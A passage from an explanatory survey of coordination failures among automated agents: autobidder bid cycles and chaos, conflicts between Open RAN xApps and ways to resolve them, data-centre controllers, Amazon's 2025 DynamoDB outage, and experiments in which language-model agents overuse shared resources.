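|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales available to it | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Each advertiser would pay $8 in total, so liquid welfare is $32. A reserve price of $1 brings in $15, and reserve prices of $2, $4 and $8 bring in $14, $12 and $8. The best single price therefore collects less than half of the liquid welfare. Here η is 8. Adding an advertiser that will pay $16 per sale and doubling the other advertisers' quantities raises η to 16 and liquid welfare to $80, but raises the best revenue only to $31.

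A channel that sets its price alone can always collect a share of order 1/log η of the value of its own slots, because autobidders with target costs bid at least their targets. The platform can't collect more than the total liquid welfare by pricing the channels jointly, so the channels' guaranteed revenue limits how much it can lose by letting them set prices separately. Aggarwal, Perlroth and Zhao construct a market where the loss is as large as this limit.

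They find a smaller loss with publisher floors in a special case where there is one advertiser with a target cost, each channel sells a random sample of the same pool of slots, and the channels' pricing strategies meet a mild condition. In the worst case, joint pricing then earns k times as much as separate pricing, where k is the number of channels. Under joint pricing, all the channels keep their reserve prices low. Under separate pricing, the large channels still do, but the small ones charge high prices. This is probably because a large channel that uses up the advertiser's room under its target cost mostly reduces its own sales, while a small one mostly reduces the others'.

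A company that owns all the channels can set their prices together, although working out exactly how the bidders would respond is computationally hard. Rival platforms create the same externality, but an agreement among them on reserve prices would be price fixing.

### Bids that go round in circles

Most of these bounds assume that the bids have settled. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, ask whether they ever do. They use a simple rule for adjusting an autobidder's multiplier m:

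dm/dt = V − P

V is the value the agent is winning, again measured as the most its target would let it pay, and P is what it is paying. If it pays $8 for slots worth $10, its multiplier rises, and if it pays $12 for them, its multiplier falls. Many control systems work this way, including those that regulate building temperature.

The rule keeps a running total of V − P in the multiplier. If the multiplier always stays between 0 and 10, the agent can't have overspent by more than $10 in total, however long it runs. Over 1,000 periods, that averages at most a cent per period. An owner who checks only the average return may therefore see nothing wrong while the bids swing widely.

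With two autobidders, the multipliers always converge in this model. The market may have more than one stable equilibrium, and the starting multipliers then determine which one it reaches. With three autobidders, the multipliers can cycle forever. Suppose the boot firm usually sets the price that the sandal firm pays, the sandal firm sets the price for a sock firm, and the sock firm sets the price for the boot firm. When the boot firm bids more, the sandal firm has to bid less. The sock firm then gets cheaper slots and bids more, which raises the boot firm's costs until it has to bid less too. The boot firm's lower bid then sets off the opposite changes, which lead it to bid more again. Biologists have built a ring of three genes that oscillates for the same reason, with each gene suppressing the next.

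In this model, market conditions stay the same from one period to the next, and every agent knows exactly what each slot is worth. The cycles come entirely from the agents' responses to one another, so predicting sales better wouldn't stop them.

### Chaos

Cycles are predictable, but the same rule can also produce chaos, where a tiny difference in the starting bids grows until the later bids are very different. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show this in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* by designing a market that imitates Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit whose voltages are known to behave chaotically.

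Each voltage in the circuit corresponds to one autobidder's multiplier. A higher voltage in one part of the circuit can raise the voltage in another, but a higher bid only makes things harder for rivals. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore add, for each of these multipliers m, a helper autobidder whose own multiplier stays close to 3 − m. When m rises, the helper bids less, so slots become cheaper for a third autobidder, which can then bid more. The researchers choose the slots and reserve prices to reproduce the rest of the circuit's behaviour.

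They prove that such a market can follow the circuit's equations as closely as one likes. This doesn't guarantee that the chaos survives, so they also simulate the market. In the simulation, small differences grow about tenfold every 16 units of the model's time, so an error of one part in a million would become as large as the bids after roughly 100 units. The multipliers stay between about 1.1 and 1.9 throughout, so none of the agents is bidding unreasonably.

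Chaos needs far less machinery when agents adjust their bids in separate steps. Take two bidders and two slots, where each bidder values one slot at $2 and the other at $1, with their preferences reversed. If both start with the same multiplier m, each wins its preferred slot and pays the other's bid, which is m dollars. After each round they update the multiplier to

m · exp(s(2 − m))

where s is the step size, or *learning rate*. The multiplier stays put at 2, where each bidder pays exactly what its slot is worth. For s below 1, it settles there. At s ≈ 1.10 it can alternate between 1 and 3, because each correction overshoots. From s ≈ 1.61 upward, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the rule is chaotic. With s = 1.7, for example, a multiplier that starts at 1.00 is 5.10 after twelve rounds, but one that starts at 1.01 is 2.47.

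A step size of 1.7 is very large. The guarantees for bidding algorithms in Aggarwal and colleagues' survey usually use a step size of about one over the square root of the number of auctions, or 0.01 for 10,000 auctions. But stability here depends on the step size multiplied by the value won between updates. An agent with a step size of 0.01 that waits for 100 of these auctions before each update would be at the point where it stops settling. Agents that update rarely, or wait days for sales reports, may therefore be unstable even with a small step size.

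These two bidders each still win their preferred slot in every round, so welfare stays at its maximum of $4, and average revenue is also $4. In another example, a single autobidder faces a range of fixed reserve prices and corrects its bids too strongly. Its bids become chaotic even without a rival, and average welfare and revenue both fall well below what they would be with smaller corrections.

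One possible fix is to stop the multiplier from falling below 1, since bidding less than a slot is worth never helps an autobidder with a target. Anagnostides and colleagues find that this removes the chaos in the two-slot example and leaves a two-step cycle. But with s = 1.7, the multiplier then alternates between 1 and 5.47, so each bidder pays an average of about $3.24 for a slot worth $2. Without the limit, very low bids in some rounds would offset the overspending in others.

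Bids do settle in some markets. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) gives conditions, based on how each agent's spending responds to changes in the bid multipliers, under which agents adjusting their multipliers reach a unique equilibrium. One complication is that when rivals raise their bids, a firm that outbids them by a wide margin keeps the same slots but pays more for them.

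### Average value when bids don't settle

Bids can stay unstable without wasting much value on average. Gaitonde and colleagues first proved such a guarantee for bidders with budgets, and *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) extended it to bidders that also have return targets. If every bidder uses the 2023 paper's algorithm, expected liquid welfare over the whole run is at least half of the best possible, whether or not the bids settle.

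The autobidder keeps one multiplier for its budget and another for its return target. In each round it bids with the smaller of the two, then updates both according to what it won and paid. Each multiplier reflects how far the agent has stayed under the corresponding limit. The agent never breaks either limit, and it needs to know only the result of the bid it actually made.

The proof resembles the one for settled bids. A firm that should have won a slot but didn't must have faced a high price, which means the seller collected money from someone else. The seller's revenue is part of liquid welfare, so it makes up for some of the lost value. The running totals let Lucier and colleagues apply this argument to the whole sequence of auctions without knowing where the bids are heading.

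In simulations, the multipliers sometimes failed to settle in the time available, but liquid welfare was still high compared with that of other algorithms. Two simpler methods did badly because they broke their limits by a wide margin.

The guarantee requires every bidder to run the same algorithm, which is plausible when the platform supplies the autobidders but less so when some advertisers use outside software. It also isn't enough for each algorithm to perform well for its own advertiser. Lucier and colleagues point out that in repeated auctions with budgets, every bidder can do almost as well as it could have with any fixed strategy while the group gets an arbitrarily small share of the highest possible total value.

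### What nobody has measured

All of these results come from proofs and simulations, which show that rival autobidders can waste up to half of the available value in second-price auctions, but not how much they waste on Google or Meta. Measuring that would require knowing what each slot was worth to every bidder, including the losers. The platforms have estimates of these values, but advertisers see only their own results.

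It is also unclear whether live bids cycle or behave chaotically. The models hold the slots and their values fixed, while real demand changes by the hour and advertisers keep editing their targets. These changes could keep a cycle from forming or start new ones. They would also make a cycle hard to recognise, because bids that rise every evening may only reflect an increase in shoppers at that time.

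## Control programs from different vendors in one network or data centre

Autobidders interfere with one another through prices, but agents in a mobile network can interfere more directly, by changing the same setting on the same base station. A mobile operator traditionally bought its base stations and the software that tuned them from one vendor, which resolved any conflicts between its own programs. *Open RAN* (open radio access network) lets the operator combine parts from several vendors. Control programs called *xApps* run side by side on a shared controller, reading measurements from the base stations and adjusting settings on a timescale of 10 milliseconds to 1 second.

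Each xApp is an agent, and one operator deploys them all, so the operator has the authority to define a better overall result. But it didn't write the xApps and usually can't rewrite their goals. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *QACM*, find problems with two ways around this. A single program that did every job would make the operator dependent on one vendor again. Programs that decide jointly would have to exchange data, which rival vendors may not want to share. Tolls and difference rewards only work on programs built to respond to them, and the operator usually can't change the xApps to do so. Much of the research therefore tries to reconcile the xApps' requests after they have made them.

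### Four programs that all change transmit power

Four xApps appear repeatedly in this research. The settings below come from QACM. A *handover* moves a phone's connection from one base station to another.

| xApp | What it tries to improve | Settings it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Handover reliability | Fewer dropped calls and failed handovers | Transmit power, and how much stronger a neighbouring signal must be, and for how long, before a phone switches |
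| Load balance | Traffic spread evenly over base stations | Transmit power, antenna tilt, and some of the same handover settings |
| Coverage | Strong signals and fast downloads | Transmit power, antenna tilt |
| Energy saving | Less electricity used, more data sent per unit of energy | Transmit power |

All four change transmit power, and they want different values for it. Wadud and colleagues simulate a clash between two of them, with two base stations and ten phones:

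1. The coverage program has set the transmit power to 40 dBm. This is a logarithmic scale, on which 40 dBm is 10 watts.
2. To save electricity, the energy program requests 6 dBm, or about 4 milliwatts.
3. The base stations apply the latest request, so their transmit power falls by a factor of about 2,500.
4. The phones receive a much weaker signal, and the download rate drops to 39% below the coverage program's target.

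The energy program has comfortably met its target. Its metric doesn't include download rates, so the damage to them isn't counted. If nobody steps in, the coverage program will presumably request more power again, and the energy program will cut it again.

### Which conflicts an operator can see coming

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the Open RAN specifications, divides conflicts into three types. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) gives an example of each and proposes a way to detect it.

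In a *direct conflict*, two xApps try to set the same parameter to different values. For example, one xApp assigns a phone to one base station, and a moment later another assigns it to a different one. The controller can catch this before it does any harm by keeping a log of every change still in effect and comparing each new request with it.

In an *indirect conflict*, the xApps change different settings that affect the same thing. For example, one xApp tilts an antenna while another changes the bias that makes phones favour a particular base station. Both actions move the boundary at which phones switch base stations. The controller can detect this in advance too, but only if someone has told it that the two settings are related.

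An *implicit conflict* comes from a connection nobody has listed. An xApp meant to improve service for one group of users may disturb another xApp meant to reduce handovers, in ways that are hard to trace. The controller can only wait for performance to drop, look up which settings changed shortly before, and count how often the same changes precede a drop. Once it has found the connection, the operator can add it to the list. Later conflicts of this kind are then indirect, and the controller can anticipate them. Adamczyk and Kliks tested detection of the first two types in a simulation, but not the third.

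Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, complain that some papers call a conflict implicit when the Alliance would call it indirect. Once a metric falls below its limit, their detector identifies the type of conflict in about half a millisecond. They report 100% accuracy, but only on five invented xApps whose connections they had defined themselves. The detector also labels a drop as an implicit conflict whenever no other rule fits, so on a live network it might attribute a slowdown to an xApp when a crowd of new users caused it.

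The number of conflicts is a poor measure of their severity. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) ran two kinds of xApp on real radio equipment with five phones. In 17 minutes, their detector logged 147 direct conflicts, 49 indirect ones and 11 that might have been implicit. One xApp divided the cell's capacity among three groups of users and never gave any group more than 39%. The other guaranteed 40% to one phone in each group. None of these guarantees could be met, and together they came to 120% of the cell's capacity. Each round of guarantees produced three direct conflicts and one indirect conflict, so the direct and indirect counts mostly reflect how often the researchers triggered the second xApp and how long the detector ignored repeats.

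Sinha and colleagues didn't measure whether any phone got worse service. Service may not have suffered, because the base station enforced the limits loosely. In one stretch of the test, groups used more than their assigned share in 39% of the readings. Ordinary swings in traffic could have produced the same pattern as the 11 possible implicit conflicts.

### Where the 50% figure comes from

The QACM paper says that download rates fall by about 50% when an energy-saving xApp and a throughput-maximising xApp run together. The figure comes from *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), which used a network emulator with one base station and six phones. The throughput xApp alone delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second to the phones that used the most data. The energy xApp alone limited those phones to about 5 of the 50 available blocks of radio capacity. When both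 ran, the allocation swung back and forth. The download rate was about half what the throughput xApp had achieved alone, and the phones used more capacity than under the energy xApp alone.

This is a real loss, but the two programs weren't optimising anything. Every 250 milliseconds, each drew a new allocation at random around a fixed average, regardless of network conditions. If one program keeps writing a high number and the other a low one, the download rate will end up somewhere in between. Programs that respond to conditions could do better. As Brach del Prever and colleagues point out, a throughput program would also release capacity when demand is low, which is what the energy program is meant to do. Responsive programs could also do worse if each reacted to the other's changes by making a bigger one.

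The paper's other figures for the same pair are lower, with a 31.8% loss of throughput in a comparison of the two programs and up to 30% in the abstract. For two programs with similar allocations, the loss was about 16%. Some apparent losses also helped other users. One program gave less capacity to heavy data users than another, but it gave 51% more to users who needed fast responses, and the data waiting to be sent to them fell by 84%. Whether that is a loss depends on how the operator weighs the two groups.

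Experience with real xApps was scarce when this work began. Hoffmann, Janji and colleagues (2023) developed four xApps and reported in *Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation* that they couldn't test several at once because the available platforms had no component for handling conflicts.

### Keeping conflicting programs apart

PACIFISTA is a screening system that an operator uses before deploying an xApp. It runs each program in a test network and records how often the program chooses each setting and what happens to performance. It then scores the difference between two programs' records from 0 to 1. The operator sets a limit on this score, and the system adds programs in order of priority, leaving out any whose score with an already chosen program exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.25, the first of the paper's random programs could run alongside only one of the other four.

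This screening prevents some conflicts, but it means doing without useful programs. It also relies on test conditions that resemble the live network. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) notes that PACIFISTA doesn't choose between individual requests once the programs are running, and *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) argues that screening can't check whether the remaining loss of performance is tolerable.

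### Blocking, softening and ranking requests

The simplest way to handle a conflict in a running network is to *cancel* the offending request. The controller can also *dampen* it, for example by allowing a power reduction of 5 dB instead of 10. Under a *priority* rule, one xApp's requests take precedence whenever the two conflict.

When two control programs conflict, a priority rule determines which one performs worse, but it doesn't prevent the loss. Adamczyk and Kliks simulated a network of 19 base stations and 380 users with a handover program and a load-balancing program. Giving priority to the handover program reduced handovers by more than 7% but increased blocked calls, which occur when the network is too busy to connect a caller. Giving priority to load balancing reduced blocked calls by more than 7% but increased dropped connections and handovers.

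A compromise can sometimes work better than either program's preferred setting. In a 2024 study of energy saving, Wadud and colleagues had the energy program request a transmit power of 3 dBm (2 milliwatts) and the handover program then request 50 dBm (100 watts). They ran 500 simulations for five responses: applying the latest request, returning to a default, favouring the energy program, favouring the handover program, and using QACM. Energy efficiency was about twice as high under QACM as when either program had priority. The compromise served even the energy program's goal better because its metric was data sent per unit of energy, and very low power saves electricity but gets little data through. Compared with applying the latest request, QACM also reduced lost connections by about 17% and handovers by 2.2%.

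### Bargaining over a setting

Bargaining methods ask each xApp to predict how well it would do at every possible value of the disputed setting, and then look for a compromise. *Nash welfare* picks the value p that gives the highest product of the programs' scores:

U₁(p) · U₂(p) · … · Uₙ(p)

With positive scores, multiplication favours balance. Two programs that score 5 each have a product of 25, while scores of 9 and 1 have the same sum but a product of only 9. Nash welfare takes no account of whether either program reaches its target, though. QACM, which stands for quality-of-service-aware conflict mitigation, is built around targets. It minimises

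1000 · (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) − s²

Here d is how far a program falls short of its target, w is the weight the operator gives that program, and s is the number of programs that reach their targets. In the conflict over transmit power, QACM selects 15 dBm, or about 32 milliwatts. At that power, the energy program just meets its target, and the coverage program's shortfall shrinks from 39% to 3%. Maximising Nash welfare gives 6 dBm, the value the energy program requested.

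That comparison probably makes QACM look better than it is. Wadud and colleagues convert each program's results to scores that are negative when performance is below average. Multiplying two negative scores gives a positive number, so a setting that is bad for two programs can look good. This may have happened in another of their examples, where three programs work best with a setting at 0, 20 and −45 respectively. Maximising Nash welfare gives −45, which is ideal for the third program but misses the targets of the other two. A standard Nash bargain avoids the problem by measuring each side's gain over what it would get without an agreement.

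One weakness of QACM is that it gives no credit for doing better than the target. In one example, the first program does best at a value of 18 and the second at 25. QACM with equal weights picks about 27, where both programs meet their targets. They would also meet them at 25, and if each program's score falls steadily beyond its peak, both would score higher there.

Both methods also depend on accurate predictions. If a vendor's xApp supplied its own predictions, the vendor could exaggerate how much any compromise would harm it, and the controller could not easily detect this.

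### Deciding whether to intervene

Resolving a conflict takes computing time and can interrupt useful adjustments, and some conflicts disappear by themselves. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, published in October, propose that the controller first estimate whether intervening is worth the trouble:

U = η · L − ξ · u − C

L is the expected loss if the controller does nothing, and η is the share of that loss the remedy would remove. C is the cost of intervening, and ξ · u is a penalty for uncertainty. The controller calculates U for six remedies, including cancelling, dampening, priority, Nash welfare and QACM, and chooses the one with the highest U.

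The controller intervenes if the score U is above 0.18 and the uncertainty isn't too great. It leaves the conflict alone if U is below −0.02, and otherwise waits and checks again. After two delays, or 20 milliseconds, it has to intervene. Suppose a remedy removes 88% of the expected loss, with a cost of 0.10 and an uncertainty penalty of 0.02. A conflict with an expected loss of 0.5 scores 0.32, so the controller intervenes. If the expected loss is 0.2, the score is 0.056 and the controller waits. If it is 0.1, the score is −0.032 and the controller leaves the conflict alone.

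Wadud and colleagues simulated this 30 times with all four xApps. There were 118 conflicts per run on average, of which the controller deferred 66.8%, resolved 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%. They emphasise that each intervention achieved 3.9 times as much as it would have under a policy of always intervening. The full comparison is less favourable:

| Policy | Interventions per run | Score per intervention | Score per conflict |
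|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0 | – | 0 |
| Proposed triage | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Intervene whenever U is above zero | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |

Always intervening produced a higher score per conflict than the proposed method, 0.034 against 0.027. The proposed method's average per intervention is high because its controller picks the most rewarding cases and passes up many smaller gains. The score, U, already subtracts the cost of intervening, so passing up those gains would make sense only if the controller could handle few conflicts or if interventions had other costs that U left out. An operator that trusts the score should intervene whenever it is positive, and this rule did best.

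Waiting could still help if many conflicts ended by themselves, but the simulation didn't test this because it scored each conflict without carrying out the decision and tracking its effect on the network. Nearly half of the interventions happened only because the controller had run out of delays, and these scored an average of 0.042, compared with 0.210 for the others. All of the scores come from the researchers' own formula, so they don't measure download speed or electricity use.

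*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), a follow-up in November, let the decisions affect the simulated network. The network had 13 base stations and 117 phones, and the coverage and energy programs again disagreed about transmit power. The controller predicts the weakest signal after both requests, with a margin of error of 3.36 dB based on its past mistakes. It accepts the requests if the signal would stay above the minimum even at the low end of that margin, intervenes if the signal would be too weak even at the high end, and otherwise waits for up to two half-second cycles.

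| Policy | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Energy (joules) | Signal below minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply every request | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Coverage always has priority | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
| Triage | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

Triage raised throughput by 17% and cut energy use by 2.6% compared with applying every request. This is better evidence of a coordination failure than a count of incompatible requests, because results improved on both programs' goals at once.

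The paper is weaker evidence for leaving conflicts alone. In a run with 400 conflicts, triage intervened 280 times, 30% less often than the priority rule. But it deferred another 101, and during a deferral the controller holds back the energy program's power cut. In the paper's example, deferring and intervening send the same command to the base station. Counting deferrals, triage altered 381 of the 400 pairs of requests, only 4.75% fewer than the priority rule. Because triage left so few conflicts untouched, it is hard to say why it did better than the priority rule. It may have done better because it sometimes allows part of a power cut.

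### Two programs controlling one processor

Data-centre engineers met this problem long before Open RAN. In *Coordinating Multiple Autonomic Managers to Achieve Specified Power-Performance Tradeoffs*, Kephart, Chan and colleagues (2007) describe work at IBM with one program that managed application performance and another that managed server power. Without coordination, the two could work against each other. The researchers coordinated them by defining a single score that combined performance and power.

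*No "Power" Struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008) examined a larger set of controllers, using records from 180 servers at nine companies. Two of them change the speed of the same processor. One saves energy by running the processor only as fast as its workload requires. The other slows the processor down when the server exceeds its power limit.

Suppose the work would keep the processor busy 60% of the time at full speed, and the energy-saving controller is set to keep it busy 75% of the time. The controller sets the speed to 80% of the maximum, since 60/80 is 75%. Then the power limiter cuts the speed to 70%. The processor is now busy 86% of the time, which is above the 75% target, so the energy-saving controller raises the speed back to 80%. The server goes over its power limit again and may overheat.

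Raghavendra and colleagues solved this by letting only the energy-saving controller set the speed. When the server uses too much power, the limiter raises that controller's target from 75% to 86%, and the controller then sets the speed to 70%. Neither controller has to bargain or predict what the other will do. This works when one company can redesign both programs, or when a vendor lets others adjust a suitable target.

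### Amazon's October 2025 outage

Even copies of the same program can clash, as happened at Amazon on the night of 19 October 2025. The company's database service DynamoDB became unreachable in its Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. Many other Amazon services depend on DynamoDB, and some did not recover until the following afternoon. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (Amazon, 2025) explains the cause.

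To reach DynamoDB, other computers look up its name in the internet's address system and get a list of numerical addresses. One program at Amazon regularly drew up new plans for these lists. Three copies of a second program, which Amazon calls the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies worked independently so that the service could survive the loss of one. The failure took five steps:

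1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. This included the old plan, which was now in use.
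5. The deletion removed every address for the regional service. It also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair, so engineers had to restore them by hand.

The Enactors all had the same job and no competing metrics to optimise, so this was miscoordination in Hammond and colleagues' sense. In Open RAN terms it was a direct conflict, which should be the easiest kind to catch in advance. Amazon had a check for it, but the check failed because each Enactor ran it only once, at the start, and another Enactor could change the record before the first one wrote to it. A conflict checker for xApps would have the same flaw if it compared requests with an outdated log.

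A different piece of automation, the load-balancing system, prolonged the disruption. Amazon was starting new servers faster than it could send out their network settings, so these servers failed their tests at first and then passed. The system kept removing servers from service and putting them back until engineers switched off its automatic response at 9:36 the next morning. Amazon also disabled the DynamoDB address automation worldwide until it could fix the timing error, and said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when servers fail their tests.

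## Experiments with language-model agents that share a resource

Amazon's Enactors clashed because each copy followed a fixed procedure that took no account of the others. An agent built on a language model gets its goal in ordinary words and reasons about each step. It could therefore take into account that others need the same resource and limit its own use. Researchers have tested this in small games where they can calculate the best achievable result. The agents often waste much of the resource, and in some games they do worse than agents that choose at random.

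### Running down a reserve that refills itself

GovSim, an early example, gives five agents a shared resource that renews itself, such as the fish in a lake, and lets them talk to each other. Piatti and colleagues (2024) found in *Cooperate or Collapse* that only the largest models ever kept the resource going. Even the best model had a survival rate below 54%, and communication was key to the successes.

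Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, took away the talking and looked for the point at which overuse begins. Four copies of one model each manage the electricity of a customer that also generates some of its own. Every customer has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so the four together are short of 11 kWh per round. They can take it from a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh, buy it from the grid or switch off some of their demand. The reserve refills each day by

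r · S · (1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r is the refill rate. The refill is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and peaks at rK/4 when it is half full. By changing only r, the researchers made the shortfall equal to 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak refill.

The prompt instructs each agent to keep its own customer supplied for as long as the run lasts. It mentions that the reserve is finite and that heavy use can reduce its capacity for everyone, but contains no instruction to preserve it. A run lasts 24 rounds, which the agents aren't told. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average over ten runs.

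| Demand ÷ peak refill | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

The reserve doesn't refill once it is empty. At the highest demand, the agents practically emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. The average round in which they first did so ranged from 14 to 20, depending on the model.

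Over the first 12 rounds, the agents requested almost exactly as much energy as they were short of. Their requests averaged 1.21 times the peak refill, ranging from 1.04 for GPT to 1.48 for Gemini, though some of Gemini's requests may have been for energy its agents had put in earlier the same day. Their main failure was not cutting back. With a peak refill of 9.17 kWh, they could have kept the reserve half full by saving a total of 1.83 kWh a night, or about 0.46 kWh each, which is less than 5% of their demand.

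The agents had to save far more electricity later. Grok's agents spent about ten rounds with an empty reserve and a shortfall of 11 kWh a night, but took only 28 kWh from the grid in the whole run. They presumably covered most of the rest by switching things off, which would have saved about 2 kWh per agent per night.

### What patient, selfish agents would do

The prompt asks each agent to look after itself, which might explain the result. To check this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what two kinds of ideal decision-maker would do. A *social planner* chooses one policy for all four agents to maximise total service. Under *open access*, each agent chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. Both calculations count a kWh bought from the grid as twice as bad as a kWh switched off.

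Both benchmarks also need a *discount factor*, which sets how much the future matters. At 0.95, each round counts 5% less than the one before it, so losing 1 kWh in every round from now on is equivalent to losing 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 kWh, today. The planner counts all 20 kWh, while a selfish agent that shares the loss equally with three others counts only 5. That is still enough to deter overdrawing in this game, so both benchmarks preserve the reserve. At a discount factor of 0.90, the selfish agent's share of the loss is only 2.5 kWh. The planner still preserves the reserve, but selfish agents under open access drain it about as badly as the language-model agents did, with average shortfalls of 36% and 58% at the two highest levels of demand.

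Moderately patient agents here could have done better for themselves by holding back, whereas no driver on Pigou's roads could do better alone. Changing the agents' incentives might not help if they don't work out the consequences. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the agents to impatient optimisers, but acknowledge that poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills would lead to the same observed behaviour.

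The open-access result is approximate. The search covered only policies that stay fixed throughout, and it stopped when no agent could improve its own result by more than about 5%, so agents could still have a small incentive to overdraw.

All three models ran with low reasoning effort, which may have made them short-sighted. High effort cut Gemini's shortfall at the highest demand from 46% to 10% but didn't reduce GPT's or Grok's, so more reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem.

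### Letting the agents make laws

Real communities often protect a shared resource by agreeing on limits and punishing people who exceed them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents this option in a version of GovSim. Five agents fish in a lake, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. After every catch, they can talk, write a law as a short computer program and vote on it. A law can cap catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents or expel a member.

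In the comparison runs, the agents could talk but couldn't make laws. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs of each.

| Lake capacity | Sustainable catch | No starvation, talk only | No starvation, talk and laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Five agents need 35 units, so laws helped only when there were more than enough units for all of them. Even that gain could be due to chance, since it isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

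When the capacity falls to 56, the lake can feed exactly four agents. The agents often proposed laws to expel someone, but only 3.4% of these proposals passed. Across all three lakes, such laws passed 1.6% of the time if the preview named the member who would go. In a separate test, agents approved an expulsion 8% of the time when it took effect at once and the ballot named the victim, but 55% of the time when the same expulsion would happen only in a later round.

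Extended reasoning raised survival in the poorest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, always by expelling members. A starting treasury of 100 units raised survival by the same amount without expulsions. The treasury could cover the 7-unit shortfall throughout the 12-round game, but the agents had to pass a law to share it out, and in most runs they failed to do so. Talk and penalties can therefore help, but only if the agents agree to use them in time.

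### Too many agents choosing the same option

A group can also waste a resource that never runs out if too many agents want it at the same time. Economists study this with the *El Farol problem*, named after a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. People decide separately whether to go, so if they all expect the bar to be empty, they will all go and it will be crowded.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, used a version in which N agents each decide every round whether to request one unit of a resource with C units available. If four agents share two units and each tosses a coin to decide, five of the 16 equally likely combinations of choices have three or four requests, so the resource is overloaded in 31.25% of rounds. An engineer can plan for this rate even though nobody can predict which rounds will be overloaded.

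Now suppose the agents reason alike from the same attendance history, so they always make the same choice. Each still requests half the time, but now either all four do or none does, and the overload rate rises to 50%. In general, the variance of total demand is

N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

where p is each agent's chance of making a request and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. With four agents, perfect correlation makes the variance four times as large as independent choice does.

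Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models may synchronise their requests more easily, but this can't fully explain the larger models' overload rate. If the agents had requested the resource half the time on average, they couldn't have overloaded it in more than two-thirds of rounds, however their requests were correlated. The larger models must also have made too many requests. Four independent agents that each request the resource 75% of the time would overload it in 74% of rounds.

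The comparison between large and small models has other weaknesses. The runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how the researchers added randomness, and Mori and Johnson warn that these differences may have affected the result. Personality alone made a large difference. With three agents and one unit, groups of large models overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds when told to be cautious and in 89% when told to be optimistic, compared with 26% for random choice. Some of the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, were already old at the time.

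### The same evidence leads to the same choice

A November experiment with newer models isolates the effect of similar reasoning much better. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each have one job left and one round to get it done. Server A can take six jobs and server B two. An outdated status report lists A as broken, but a shared record shows that A has just completed a job.

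The group can complete at most eight jobs, by sending seven agents to A and two to B, or six to A and three to B. If every agent independently chose A with 74% probability, they would complete 7.40 on average. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to A, completing about six and leaving B almost idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many to B and averaged 4.88. Sol and Opus ran with medium reasoning effort, so the failure isn't limited to small models or models that use little reasoning.

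Self-interest doesn't explain the crowding either. If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of finishing its job there and is certain to finish it at B. Claude Haiku still chose A every time when the agents were told that nine of them were waiting.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, with no instructions on how to use it. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The researchers used the same set of prompts in both cases and changed only which agents were grouped together.

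| Jobs completed (best possible: 8) | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
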